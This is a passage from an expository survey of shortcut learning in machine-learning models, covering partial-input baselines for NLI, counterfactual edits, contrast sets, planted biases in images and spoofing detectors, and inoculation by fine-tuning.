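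Feng and colleagues gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis plus a single word from the premise, its last noun. Adding the noun raised accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the hypothesis-only version's errors. In one example, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". The classifier correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact, since the noun looks useless to a person. That label may be slightly too harsh, because children do usually smile for cameras, but the classifier still got the answer without any information about what this particular boy was doing.

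Dataset makers can easily be reassured when a model fails to answer from part of the input. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write sentence pairs about Southeast Asian culture. Their prompt banned many known cues, such as contradictions made by adding "not" and hedges like "might" in neutral hypotheses. To check the result, they asked two language models to label the hypotheses without the premises. The models' F1 scores, which penalise a model for overusing one label, were between 21% and 29%. Because these scores are below 33.3%, the researchers conclude that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts.

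There are two problems with this. First, the language models weren't trained on the dataset, so they had little chance to learn its patterns, whereas fastText was trained on hundreds of thousands of SNLI examples. Second, 33.3% is the wrong baseline. Without a premise, "neutral" is a sensible answer to every hypothesis, and a model that always gave it would get an F1 of about 17% on the balanced part of the dataset. So scores in the twenties are roughly what a cautious model would get whether or not the data contain cues.

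The researchers did find some dataset bias in their other checks. A rule that assigns "entailment" to pairs with high word overlap, "contradiction" to medium overlap and "neutral" to low overlap got an F1 of 54% on the normal portion of SEA-NLI. A similar rule based only on the length of the hypothesis got 54% on the hard portion. The researchers attribute this second result to the large share of entailments in that portion.

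### Does the full model use the same cues?

A high score on a partial-input test shows that many of the examples can be answered without the removed part. It doesn't show how a model trained on the whole input gets its answers, because the test involves training a different model.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested the full model directly. RoBERTa fine-tuned on complete SNLI pairs reached 91%, while a hypothesis-only version reached 70%. They then selected test pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a word-counting model had labeled correctly, suggesting that simple cues gave away the answer. They rewrote each premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis unchanged.

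For example, one premise had a girl walking an ox in a lush green field, and the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The edited premise puts her on the ox's back in the middle of the Sahara, so the contradiction becomes an entailment. If the full model ignored premises, it would keep giving the old answer and get close to 0% on the edited pairs. Its actual scores, on 50 pairs of each kind, were:

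| Label before the edit | Label after the edit | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

Average accuracy is 73%, so the model used the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger say that accuracy was consistently above 70%, but the model got only 21 of the 50 pairs that went from neutral to entailment right. The cues for "neutral" may be especially hard to override, or these edits may have produced harder pairs.

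Editing premises by hand is slow. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated it by replacing each premise with a random one from another pair. The two sentences are then usually unrelated, so the correct label is nearly always "neutral". They took the pairs that a model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and measured the percentage for which its answer changed after the swap, which they call the model's *attentiveness*.

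A simpler approach is to delete the premise from the full model's input. Elazar and colleagues advise against this because the model never saw an empty premise in training, so its answer may only reflect the odd input. Pfungst's blinders raised a similar worry. A swap avoids this problem because the model still gets two normal sentences.

When given an unrelated premise, the fine-tuned models changed their answer in 97% to 100% of cases on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but in only 47% to 82% on MNLI. Even the best model on MNLI kept answering "entailment" or "contradiction" for nearly a fifth of the hypotheses.

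Partial-input scores didn't predict these results well. Where a partial-input model beat always guessing the most common label by less than 10 points, the full models were mostly attentive. But where partial-input scores were high, some full models were attentive and others weren't. On three reading-comprehension datasets, partial-input models beat the most-common-label baseline by 32 to 71 points, yet the full models changed their answers more than 95% of the time.

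Elazar and colleagues also tested a model called BLIP on questions about images. It changed its answer 65% of the time when they swapped the image and 90% of the time when they swapped the question. Some of the unchanged answers were right, because "no" can be the correct answer for two different pictures. In a hand check of 25 swapped images, this happened 4 times. That doesn't seem enough to explain all of the 35% of answers that stayed the same after the image was swapped, so BLIP probably answered some questions without relying much on the picture.

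With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 changed its answer on 93% of the swapped MNLI pairs. That fell to 66% with one example of each label and 62% with three, although accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs went up. Flan-T5-XL stayed at about 99% with or without examples, so the drop does not happen in every model.

Two differences between the studies could explain why RoBERTa used the premise in one while models much like it neglected it in the other. The first is the dataset. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because random pairs from it are often not neutral. The second is the new premise. Srikanth and Rudinger's edited premises give strong evidence for a new answer, while a random premise gives none. A model that used the premise when it settled the answer, and otherwise guessed from the hypothesis, would do well on the edited premises and badly on the random ones.

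High attentiveness doesn't show good reasoning either. Two random sentences rarely share many words, so a model that answers "entailment" only when word overlap is high would do very well on the swap test and still fail HANS.

### Removing the nouns

Most of these models are now several generations old. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models, including recent ones such as Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by removing words throughout the input instead of a whole sentence. Their main test deletes every noun from both sentences. For example, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" becomes "A is not taking for any of her". People find many of the resulting pairs difficult or impossible to label, but earlier models had kept much of their accuracy on MNLI.

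To compare models that start from different scores, they calculate the share of above-chance accuracy that survives:

*R* = 100 × (*s*ₚ − *c*) / (*s*₀ − *c*),

where *s*₀ is accuracy on the original pairs, *s*ₚ is accuracy on the altered pairs and *c* is chance, here 33.3%. A fine-tuned RoBERTa fell from 87.8% to 72.8% without nouns, so it kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, or 72%.

Deleting words also pushes language models towards a single answer, which makes plain accuracy misleading. Without nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the MNLI pairs, up from 52%. Measured by plain accuracy, it kept only 22% of its above-chance performance. When a model's answer scores were available, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis subtracted each answer's average score before picking the highest. This removes a constant preference for one answer and raises DeepSeek's retained performance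 to 49%.

They compared MNLI with ANLI, a dataset whose annotators had to write hypotheses that fooled strong models. It has weaker cues in the hypothesis: a simple hypothesis-only classifier gets 42% to 43% on it, against 54% on MNLI. The table gives *R* without nouns, and its last two columns are for new sentence pairs that the researchers had built for this study:

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, without cues |
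|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 |
| Grok 4.7, reasoning | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 |

Every system that answers directly kept much more on MNLI (36% to 72%) than on ANLI (14% to 29%). Model size made little difference, at least between the two OLMo models, which had the same training data.

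Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, is the exception. When given only part of the input, it kept about as much of its accuracy on ANLI as on MNLI. This is hard to interpret because the result comes from one model, tested on only 400 pairs per dataset and scored by plain accuracy. With the full input, the model also did worse on MNLI (72%) than on ANLI (78%).

### Shortcut or memory?

MNLI has been public for years, so a language model might recognise a pair even with its nouns missing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give several reasons to doubt that memory explains the difference. RoBERTa shows the same pattern, and it learned the task from MNLI's training pairs, not its evaluation pairs. The researchers also searched the OLMo models' public training data for text from the benchmarks, and found 72% of the premises from the first round of ANLI but only 21% of those from MNLI. Accuracy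 fell about as much on pairs whose premise appeared in the data as on the others.

Their best evidence is a set of 368 new pairs. The premises come from Wikipedia text dating from after 1 September 2026, so none of the models can have seen the pairs in training. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick wrote most of the hypotheses. For 168 pairs, they followed MNLI's instructions, with MNLI pairs as examples. For another 148, they were instructed to avoid the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. The other 52 pairs each combine a sentence from an earlier version of a Wikipedia article with one from a later version. Volunteers labelled all the pairs, and the researchers kept only those where the volunteers agreed with the intended label.

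The instructions strongly affected the cues. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MNLI scored 65.5% on the MNLI-style pairs, higher than on MNLI itself, and 41.9% on the pairs without cues. A negation word appears in 39% of the MNLI-style contradictions.

With nouns removed, all eight language models, including Grok, kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cues. Memory can't be the reason, since nobody had published these pairs. The order reversed when the researchers kept only the nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no", "never" and other function words. The seven models tested this way kept 42% to 59% of their performance on the MNLI-style pairs and 62% to 74% on the pairs without cues. That is what one would expect if the advantage had come from function words.

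The older easy/hard split gives similar results on MNLI for some of the models. Removing the nouns lowered OLMo 3 32B's accuracy by 7.5 points less on easy pairs than on hard ones, and removing the whole premise lowered it by 18.1 points less. Keeping only nouns and verbs lowered accuracy more on the easy pairs. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo model behaved similarly, but GPT-4o, Mistral Large 3 and Grok did not. The researchers can't explain the difference, and they don't rule out that those models have memorised parts of MNLI.

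The evidence for shortcuts over memory is strong, but some of the robustness on MNLI-style pairs may come from a legitimate comparison of the remaining words. "Not" is a cue in MNLI, but it also affects a sentence's meaning. If the premise is that somebody is eating and the hypothesis is that they are not, a model can correctly find a contradiction by comparing the two, even with the nouns missing. Deleting "not" therefore removes real evidence along with the cue. The OLMo results without the premise count against such comparison as a full explanation, because the model has nothing to compare the hypothesis with.

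The new pairs have other limits. Most have a label from only one volunteer, and the hypotheses without cues are longer than those with cues. All eight models were given the same test, so their agreement does not count as eight independent confirmations. DeepSeek's difference of 4 points would be weak evidence by itself.

All eight models also got between 93% and 98% right on the intact pairs written to avoid the cues, so they can do the task without them. A model that still answers MNLI pairs correctly after the nouns are removed may therefore be able to draw the inference when it has the whole sentence. MNLI scores can't separate this ability from the use of cues, because both lead to the same answers.

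### When the model already knows the answer

Background knowledge, as well as cues, can let a model answer from part of the input. Poliak and colleagues noted in 2018 that a hypothesis-only model might use knowledge about the world, which they thought more defensible than using statistical quirks. This was a minor concern with small models, but it matters more with large language models because they contain a lot of such knowledge.

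Talman and Chatzikyriakidis show this with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence. They used 1,519 questions with a yes or no answer. With all the evidence removed, five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. On MNLI without premises, the same models kept only 26% to 51%. (Both figures use a measure, AUC, that doesn't depend on how readily a model says "yes".)

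BioASQ looks far worse than MNLI by this test, most likely because the language models know the biomedical facts. A simple classifier trained on the questions alone got 64.5% on the most recent ones, slightly less than the 64.9% from always giving the most common answer, so the wording of the questions reveals little about the answers. The classifier did find some signal in the older questions, so cues may have helped the language models a little there.

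Testing both a small classifier and a large language model helps explain why a model can answer from part of the input. A small classifier trained on part of the input can learn patterns in the dataset but has no medical knowledge. A large language model may answer correctly from knowledge even if the dataset has no such patterns. If only the large model succeeds, knowledge or memory is a better explanation than a pattern in the dataset, although a pattern could be too subtle for the small classifier to learn.

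### Hiding the question

In multiple-choice tests, the partial-input test usually hides the question and leaves the answer options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that language models still beat random guessing this way on MMLU and ARC, two widely used sets of exam questions. When the question was hidden, having the models reason for longer didn't significantly improve their scores.

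A model might answer a multiple-choice question from the options alone because the right option stands out, for example by being longer, or because it can infer the missing question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, tries to distinguish these two cases. It prompts a model to choose an answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It then prompts a language model to judge whether the guess matches the real question, or at least whether someone who could answer the guessed question could probably answer the real one.

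*From Small to Large* (2026) applied a similar test to twelve current models on four medical benchmarks. The strongest models reconstructed about 25% of the hidden questions from the four answer options alone. They may have remembered the questions from training or inferred them from the options, since four related diagnoses narrow down what an examiner could be asking. The models that reconstructed more questions also had higher ordinary scores, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

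The researchers also ran the reverse test, giving the models the questions without the options. The models did much worse, and the average gap between large models and their smaller counterparts grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Some of that drop is expected, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one. But the options evidently helped the smaller models more, so the ordinary multiple-choice scores made the gap look smaller than it was.

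## What happens when only the suspected feature is changed?

In a *counterfactual edit*, the tester takes an example with a known label, changes only one feature, and compares the model's answers before and after. If a photo's background changes from a lake to a farmyard and the answer changes from "duck" to "chicken", the model relied on the background for that photo. This method is more selective than hiding part of an input, which often removes real evidence along with the cue, as deleting "not" did in the MNLI pairs.

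Changing only the suspected feature is the most direct test of reliance because it compares each example with an edited copy of itself, not with other examples that may be harder. An edited photo of a duck, for example, still shows the same duck in the same pose.

Some edits, such as moving the duck to a farmyard, don't change the right answer, so the model fails if its answer changes. Other edits change the right answer but keep the suspected cue, so the model fails if its answer stays the same. Srikanth and Rudinger made edits of this second kind when they rewrote premises to change the label but kept the giveaway hypothesis.

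### Counting the flips

The *flip rate* is the share of predictions that change:

*F* = (1/*n*) Σ 1[*f*(*x*ᵢ) ≠ *f*(*x*ᵢ′)],

where *x*ᵢ is an original example, *x*ᵢ′ is its edited version, *f* is the model, and the bracket counts 1 when the two answers differ and 0 when they agree. It should be 0% for an edit that doesn't matter and 100% for one that always changes the right answer. The "attentiveness" that Elazar and colleagues measured by swapping premises is a flip rate of the second kind. With three or more labels, a flipped answer can still be wrong, so the tester also needs the accuracy on the edited examples.

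No real model has a flip rate of exactly zero, because some examples lie so close to the border between two labels that almost any edit changes the model's answer. The tester therefore needs a *control edit* of similar size that doesn't contain the cue. Suppose pasting a strip of water under each bird changes 12% of a model's answers, and pasting a plain grey strip of the same size changes 9%. Then the water accounts for only about 3 percentage points. If a language model samples its answers, the tester also needs a second run on the unedited input as a control, because the answers may differ between runs anyway.

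The direction of the flips matters too, since there is no particular reason to expect an edit that only damages the input to push answers towards the label the cue suggests.

### Contrast sets

For text, people usually have to write the edits. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the makers of a dataset edit a sample of their own test examples, making small changes that usually alter the right answer. The edited versions of an example form its *contrast set*. Because the changes are small, most accidental cues remain, and a model that relied on them will tend to repeat its old answer.

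Gardner and colleagues did this for ten datasets, in most cases at one to three minutes per edit, and tested a leading model of the time on each. For four datasets they also tested themselves, on at least 100 originals and 100 edits that other members of the team had written. The scores are percentages:

| Dataset | Task | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
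| IMDb | Judge whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Judge whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |

The models lost more points than people did on all four datasets. On Quoref, though, people lost 6.8 points, so nearly half of the model's 15.1-point drop may come from the changed examples being harder.

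They also report *consistency*, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every edit right. For IMDb this was 77.8%. IMDb has only two labels and one edit per review, so getting exactly one version right means giving both the same answer. The three scores together imply that this happened for about 22% of reviews, so the flip rate was about 78% instead of the correct 100%. Not all of the shortfall points to a shortcut, because a model that got a random 6% of the originals and a random 6% of the edits wrong would fail to flip on about 12% of reviews.

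One of the ten tasks tested a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser scored 95.7% on a standard English benchmark but got both versions right in only 17.3% of 150 such pairs. Gardner and colleagues think it uses a shortcut, deciding mainly from the three words "demanded talks with", which are the same in both sentences.

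Most of their edits don't isolate a cue like this. Turning a bad review into a good one meant changing several phrases, so a failure shows that the model missed something important but not which cue misled it. A tester who suspects a particular cue has to design edits that isolate it.

### Frames and rulers on skin lesions

Inserting an object into a photo comes closer to changing a single feature. Close-up photos of skin lesions often have a dark frame around the edge or a ruler beside the lesion, and neither affects whether the lesion is malignant. But in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023), Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski found frames in 26% of the malignant cases and 5% of the benign ones among about 4,000 hand-labelled images. They suspected that classifiers treat a frame as a sign of cancer.

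To test this, they inserted five frames in turn into every test image, about 7,500 in all, and counted the predictions that changed. They did the same with rulers. These are the averages for three networks trained in the ordinary way. F1 penalises both missed cancers and false alarms.

| Network | Inserted object | Flip rate | Main direction of flips | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
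| DenseNet121 | Frame | 25.6% | 99% to malignant | 88% | 52% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Frame | 6.7% | 95% to malignant | 87% | 74% |
| ViT | Frame | 66.6% | 100% to malignant | 89% | 32% |
| DenseNet121 | Ruler | 1.9% | 79% to benign | 90% | 85% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ruler | 2.3% | 97% to benign | 88% | 77% |
| ViT | Ruler | 2.5% | 93% to benign | 89% | 87% |

The three networks scored within about two points of each other on the original images, but a frame changed ten times as many of ViT's answers as of EfficientNet's. This difference could not have been predicted from the original scores.

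Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues don't report a control edit. A black frame also darkens the picture and may cover the edge of a large lesion, so some flips could come from that damage. But damage is a poor explanation for most of the flips, because nearly all went to "malignant", as expected from the counts. The rulers had the opposite effect, so the networks weren't calling every altered image malignant.

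The ruler result is harder to explain. In the hand-labelled images, rulers are more common beside malignant lesions (29%) than benign ones (21%), so a shortcut learned from similar images should have pushed answers towards "malignant". The researchers cite earlier work that links rulers with benign lesions, so the labelled sample may differ from the training data. Or the inserted rulers may have hidden part of the lesion. Inserting a plain strip of the same shape would have helped decide between these explanations.

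Editing a second feature can serve as a rough control. In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification Through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran (2025) altered medical images to remove signs of either the site they came from or the patient's sex. Removing signs of the site lowered a disease classifier's performance to 0.65, and the estimated benefit of the site shortcut was 9%. Removing signs of sex changed performance by 0.004, so the editing method does little harm by itself, although removing signs of the site may have required larger changes to the image.

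### Swapping the background

A background exchange cuts the object out of one photo and pastes it into another. It directly tests whether the model relies on water to recognize ducks, but cutting and pasting leaves marks, such as hard edges or the wrong lighting. The control is to paste the object onto a different background of the usual kind, such as a duck onto another lake.

Suppose a model classifies 96% of the original photos correctly. Its accuracy falls to 90% when each photo's background is replaced with another that is typical of the same class, and to 70% when the new background is typical of a different class. Of the total drop of 26 points, 6 come from pasting in a new background, and the remaining 20 measure how much the model relies on the background.

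Waterbirds already includes this control, because the birds on their usual backgrounds are also pasted cut-outs. Marks from pasting therefore can't explain the network's low worst-group accuracy.

Changing the background can also change the right answer. A sailing ship on a mantelpiece is probably a model ship, and a tester who keeps the label "ship" may count a sensible answer as a failure. As with a challenge set, people should label at least a sample of the edited images without seeing the originals.

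### Does a model know which camera took the picture?

People can't see some cues, so looking through the photos won't reveal them. The camera, the lens settings and the JPEG compression leave faint traces in the pixels. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for these traces in *vision encoders*, which turn an image into a list of numbers that other programs use to classify or search for images. A simple classifier trained on those numbers alone predicted camera and image-processing details much better than chance.

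That result shows only that the encoder's output contains the cue. A network's later layers can discard information that its earlier layers encoded. In a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, the traces became easier to detect up to the third of five blocks of layers and then harder in the deeper ones.

Another of their experiments does test reliance. They labelled each test image by finding the most similar images in a reference set, and did this twice with the same photos. In one run, the reference images of the right class had the same JPEG settings as the test image, and those of the other classes had different settings. In the other run, the wrong classes shared the test image's settings. Only the processing differed between the runs, so any difference in accuracy must come from the traces it left.

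The difference was probably modest for an ordinarily trained network. For a ResNet50 trained on computer-generated pictures, it was 2.0 points for JPEG settings and 6.1 points for resizing, which Stojnić and colleagues call comparable to training on ordinary ImageNet photos. For cameras, they used a search task in which the right match came from a different type of camera than the query, such as a digital camera instead of a phone. They compared the success rate when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query with the rate when they came from a different type. This also showed that the traces interfere with recognition.

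There is good evidence that encoders pick up traces of the camera used to take an image, and some evidence that comparisons between images rely on those traces. The second finding depends on a setup that made the traces as helpful or as misleading as possible. A classifier trained on top of the encoder might learn to ignore them.

### When an edit removes real evidence

Some edits are hard to interpret because they destroy information the model is supposed to use. This problem comes up in *voice anti-spoofing*, the task of telling recordings of real people from synthetic or converted speech. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for this task, real and fake recordings differ in how much silence they contain, especially at the start.

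Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tested several detectors on recordings edited in different ways. They reason that silence contains hardly any traces of speech synthesis, so a detector that does worse when silence is added must have relied on the silence. Cutting out all sound below 2 kHz, by contrast, removes much of the speech. Every detector they tried did worse after that edit, and they conclude that it removed legitimate evidence. This is plausible but not certain, because detectors trained on the same data could also share a shortcut in the low frequencies.

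They measured the damage as a relative increase in detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error:

δ = (cost after edit − cost before) / cost before.

When Rubio and colleagues put four seconds of silence before each fake recording, δ was 63.7 for a detector trained without any trimming of silence and 0.49 for one trained with random trimming. Much of that gap arises because δ is relative to the starting cost, which was only 0.004 for the first detector and 0.203 for the second. The absolute rise in cost was about 0.25 for the first and 0.10 for the second. This still suggests that the detector trained without trimming relied more on silence. But Rubio and colleagues go too far in calling the detectors trained with trimming fully decoupled from silence. The one tested here also still had the higher cost after the edit.

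The same problem affects their comparison between datasets. For the untrimmed detector, δ fell from 63.7 on the older dataset to 0.57 on ASVspoof 2021, which they call a sharp drop. But the detector's starting cost on ASVspoof 2021 was 0.302, so its cost rose by about 0.17, compared with 0.25 on the older dataset. A tester should report the scores before and after an edit as well as their ratio.

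The edit may also have done more than intended. The detectors take in about four seconds of audio, so if the software cropped the recordings after adding four seconds of silence at the start, it would have cut off nearly all the speech. Adding silence at the end avoids most of this problem but still raised the untrimmed detector's cost considerably, to about 0.18. Cropping is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

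### Planting a bias on purpose

With real data, experimenters rarely know how strongly a cue predicts the label, or whether another cue always comes with it. A *planted bias* removes this uncertainty because the experimenter adds an artificial cue to the training data and decides how often it agrees with the label. The experimenter can then test whether the model relies on the cue by changing only that cue in the test data.

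In *Even Small Correlation and Diversity Shifts Pose Dataset-Bias Issues*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2023) added a coloured square to the border of every training image in nine two-class ImageNet tasks, such as construction versus insect. At a training bias of 70, for instance, 70% of one class had blue squares and 30% had red ones, and the other class had the reverse. At 50, colour would be unrelated to class. They trained ResNet-18 networks at eight bias levels from 52 to 80, with ten runs for each setting.

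Their measure of reliance is the slope of a straight line fitted to performance against training bias. If a network ignores the squares, its performance should stay the same however strongly colour predicts the class in training, and the slope should be close to zero. They report the size of each slope without its sign:

| Squares in the test images | Slope |
|---|---|
| Same colours, matched to classes as in training | 1.17 |
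| Same colours, matched to classes differently | 1.22 |
| None | 0.13 |
| New colours | 0.14 |

As the training bias increased, performance rose in the first condition and fell in the second, so the networks relied on the colour. But when the test images had no squares, or squares in new colours, the training bias had little effect on performance. The networks had evidently also learned to recognise the objects, and used the colours when they were available.

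Replacing a cue with the one that goes with another class is a stronger test than removing it. A tester who had only deleted the squares would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the networks didn't rely on them.

Bissoto and colleagues emphasise that even weak biases affect a network. At a bias of 52, a class of 1,200 images would have 624 squares in one colour and 576 in the other. Their results suggest that reliance grows gradually, with no level below which it vanishes. However, a straight line fitted to all eight bias levels implies some effect at 52 even if that effect is too small to detect, so the slope alone can't establish that a bias this weak matters in practice.

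In the camera study, Stojnić and colleagues also planted biases of different strengths by giving each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings and varying the probability that an image had its class's setting. As this probability rose, the trained network became more sensitive to JPEG settings. Strong correlations lowered its accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same planted pattern. The network also became more sensitive to resizing and better at identifying the make of the camera, although the researchers had planted no correlation with either. A model may therefore learn a group of related cues, and a test that changes only one can underestimate how much the model relies on the group.

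### Reversing the cue

The most drastic version makes the planted cue perfectly predictive in training, then reverses it at test time. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) did this on ASVspoof 2019 in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*. They applied a change such as MP3 compression to all the training recordings of one class, either real or fake. At test time, they applied it either to the same class or only to the other class.

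They measured the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where a detector rejects real speech as often as it accepts fake speech. Guessing gives 50%, and a rate near 100% means the detector almost always labels real speech as fake and fake speech as real. The table gives the results for their simplest detector, a Gaussian mixture model, which had an error rate of 7.9% on the original data. (The paper reports identical error rates for its two neural networks, which is probably a mistake.) Each range covers the results from making the change in the real training speech and from making it in the fake training speech.

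| Planted change | Same class changed at test | Other class changed at test |
|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0% | 98–100% |
| Added white noise | 0% | 100% |
| Coarser encoding of the sound (µ-law) | 0.4% | 79–82% |
| Silent stretches set to zero | 0.6–2.4% | 82–91% |
| Loudness adjustment | 7.6–7.8% | 8.4–9.0% |

The detector seemed to get every test recording right or every one wrong, depending on which recordings had MP3 compression or noise added. Changing the loudness made almost no difference, possibly because the researchers drew the new loudness at random from a wide range, so it may have been a poor guide to the class even in training.

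Shim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the detectors' scores, and its results differ between the neural networks. The regression splits the gap between the average scores for real and fake speech into a part *d* due to the class and a part due to the planted change, with strength β. The gap is *d* + 2β when the same class has the change at test as in training, and *d* − 2β when the other class has it. For AASIST, a neural network that works directly on the sound wave, white noise gave *d* = 0.50 and β = 0.60, in standard deviations of the score. The gap was 1.7 when the same class had the noise and −0.7 when the other class had it, so in the latter case the network rated fake speech as more genuine than real speech on average. For loudness, β was only 0.008.

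These experiments show which cues a detector will learn if those cues predict the class in its training data. MP3 traces and noise may not predict the class in the original recordings, so the experiments do not show that a detector trained on those recordings relies on either cue. Checking for that reliance requires editing the test recordings and leaving the training data unchanged, as Rubio and colleagues did with silence.

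## What does a failed test say about the cause, and which remedy follows?

A failed test shows that a model gets certain examples wrong, but not why. BERT got about 12% of the HANS pairs right when word overlap pointed to the wrong answer. If that happened because MNLI has so few pairs of this kind, adding some should help. If BERT couldn't learn the grammar involved, adding them would achieve little. There are four main explanations for a failure:

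- *Too few conflicting examples.* The training data gave the model little reason to avoid the shortcut. The tester can count the conflicting examples, and the model should improve quickly when it gets more of them.
- *A preference for the simpler cue.* The data contain enough conflicting examples, but the training procedure still favours the cue. The same model should learn the harder feature once someone takes the cue out of the data.
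- *An inability to do the harder case.* The model keeps failing even without the cue, after training on examples that contain everything it needs.
- *A misleading test.* The test demands something the training data never covered, or it penalises the model for using a feature that really does affect the answer. People may fail it too, or a different test of the same cue may give a different result.

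Several of these explanations can be true at once. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) cite a comparison in which RoBERTa-base did about 20% better on HANS than BERT-base. They suggest that differences in pretraining may explain the gap, so a shortage of conflicting pairs in MNLI is probably not the only reason BERT failed.

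### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Training the failed model briefly on a few challenge examples can help narrow down the cause. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) describe this method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. The tester continues training the model on a small part of the challenge set and stops when accuracy on the original development set has not improved for five passes through the new examples. The tester then scores the model on the original test set and the rest of the challenge set.

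| Challenge score | Original score | Liu and colleagues' reading | Challenge set with this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the original score | Stays high | The training data lacked variety | Added negation |
| Stays low | Stays high | The model has a weakness | Spelling errors |
| Usually rises | Falls | The two datasets conflict in some way | Numerical reasoning |

These challenge sets consist of altered or specially written NLI pairs. The negation set, for example, adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged. ESIM, one of the models in the HANS study, needed only 100 of these examples to close over 90% of the gap between its two scores, which is less than 0.03% of the number of pairs in MNLI's training set.

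Liu and colleagues conclude that the negation set exposed a gap in the training data that was easy to fill. But the added phrase is always the same, so ESIM may have learned just to ignore that phrase, and might still misjudge other sentences with a negation. The result also doesn't rule out a preference for the cue. Every hypothesis in the set has a negation, so negation doesn't help predict the label there, and even a model that strongly prefers this cue would have to use something else.

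Neither ESIM nor the simpler DA model improved much on the spelling errors. A version of ESIM that also reads individual letters did no better, so the problem isn't just that misspelled words are missing from the model's vocabulary. This is some evidence that the models can't learn to handle misspellings, but they may have needed more examples or longer training.

The numerical set has pairs such as "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" and "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement". ESIM closed the whole gap after 100 examples and DA after 750, but both became much worse on MNLI. They are unlikely to have learned arithmetic from so few pairs. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly label more than 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. The challenge set had its own dataset bias, which the models had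 probably learned.

Inoculation can lower the original score of newer models too. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) inoculated RoBERTa with 100 to 300 altered examples from a task about tables. The model improved on the altered examples but got worse on the original test sets.

Inoculation needs a reasonable balance of labels. One challenge set contains only contradictions, so a model could get a perfect score on it by learning to always answer "contradiction".

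### Did the training data contain enough to learn from?

A failed test isn't the model's fault if the training data didn't determine the right answer. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a fair test. The training data are fair if a learner that already knows the structure of the task, and memorises the result of every intermediate step it sees, would get everything right.

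Suppose the task is to decide whether an if–then statement is true, where the second part may contain "not". The training data has to include "not" applied to something true and to something false, and "if–then" with all four combinations of true and false. Four well-chosen sentences out of the possible eight cover all of these cases, leaving the other four as a fair test. If the training data never applied "not" to something false, it would give the model no basis for handling that case.

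Geiger and colleagues then built artificial NLI data that met this standard, using words such as "every", "some" and "not". Standard networks of the time still failed. Only networks designed for the task, which combine the two sentences piece by piece, did well, and even they made mistakes. The standard networks' failure is better evidence of inability than a failed inoculation, because the training data contained the necessary information. But the definition is lenient, since it imagines a learner that is given the structure of the task, which a real network has to discover.

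### Simplicity bias

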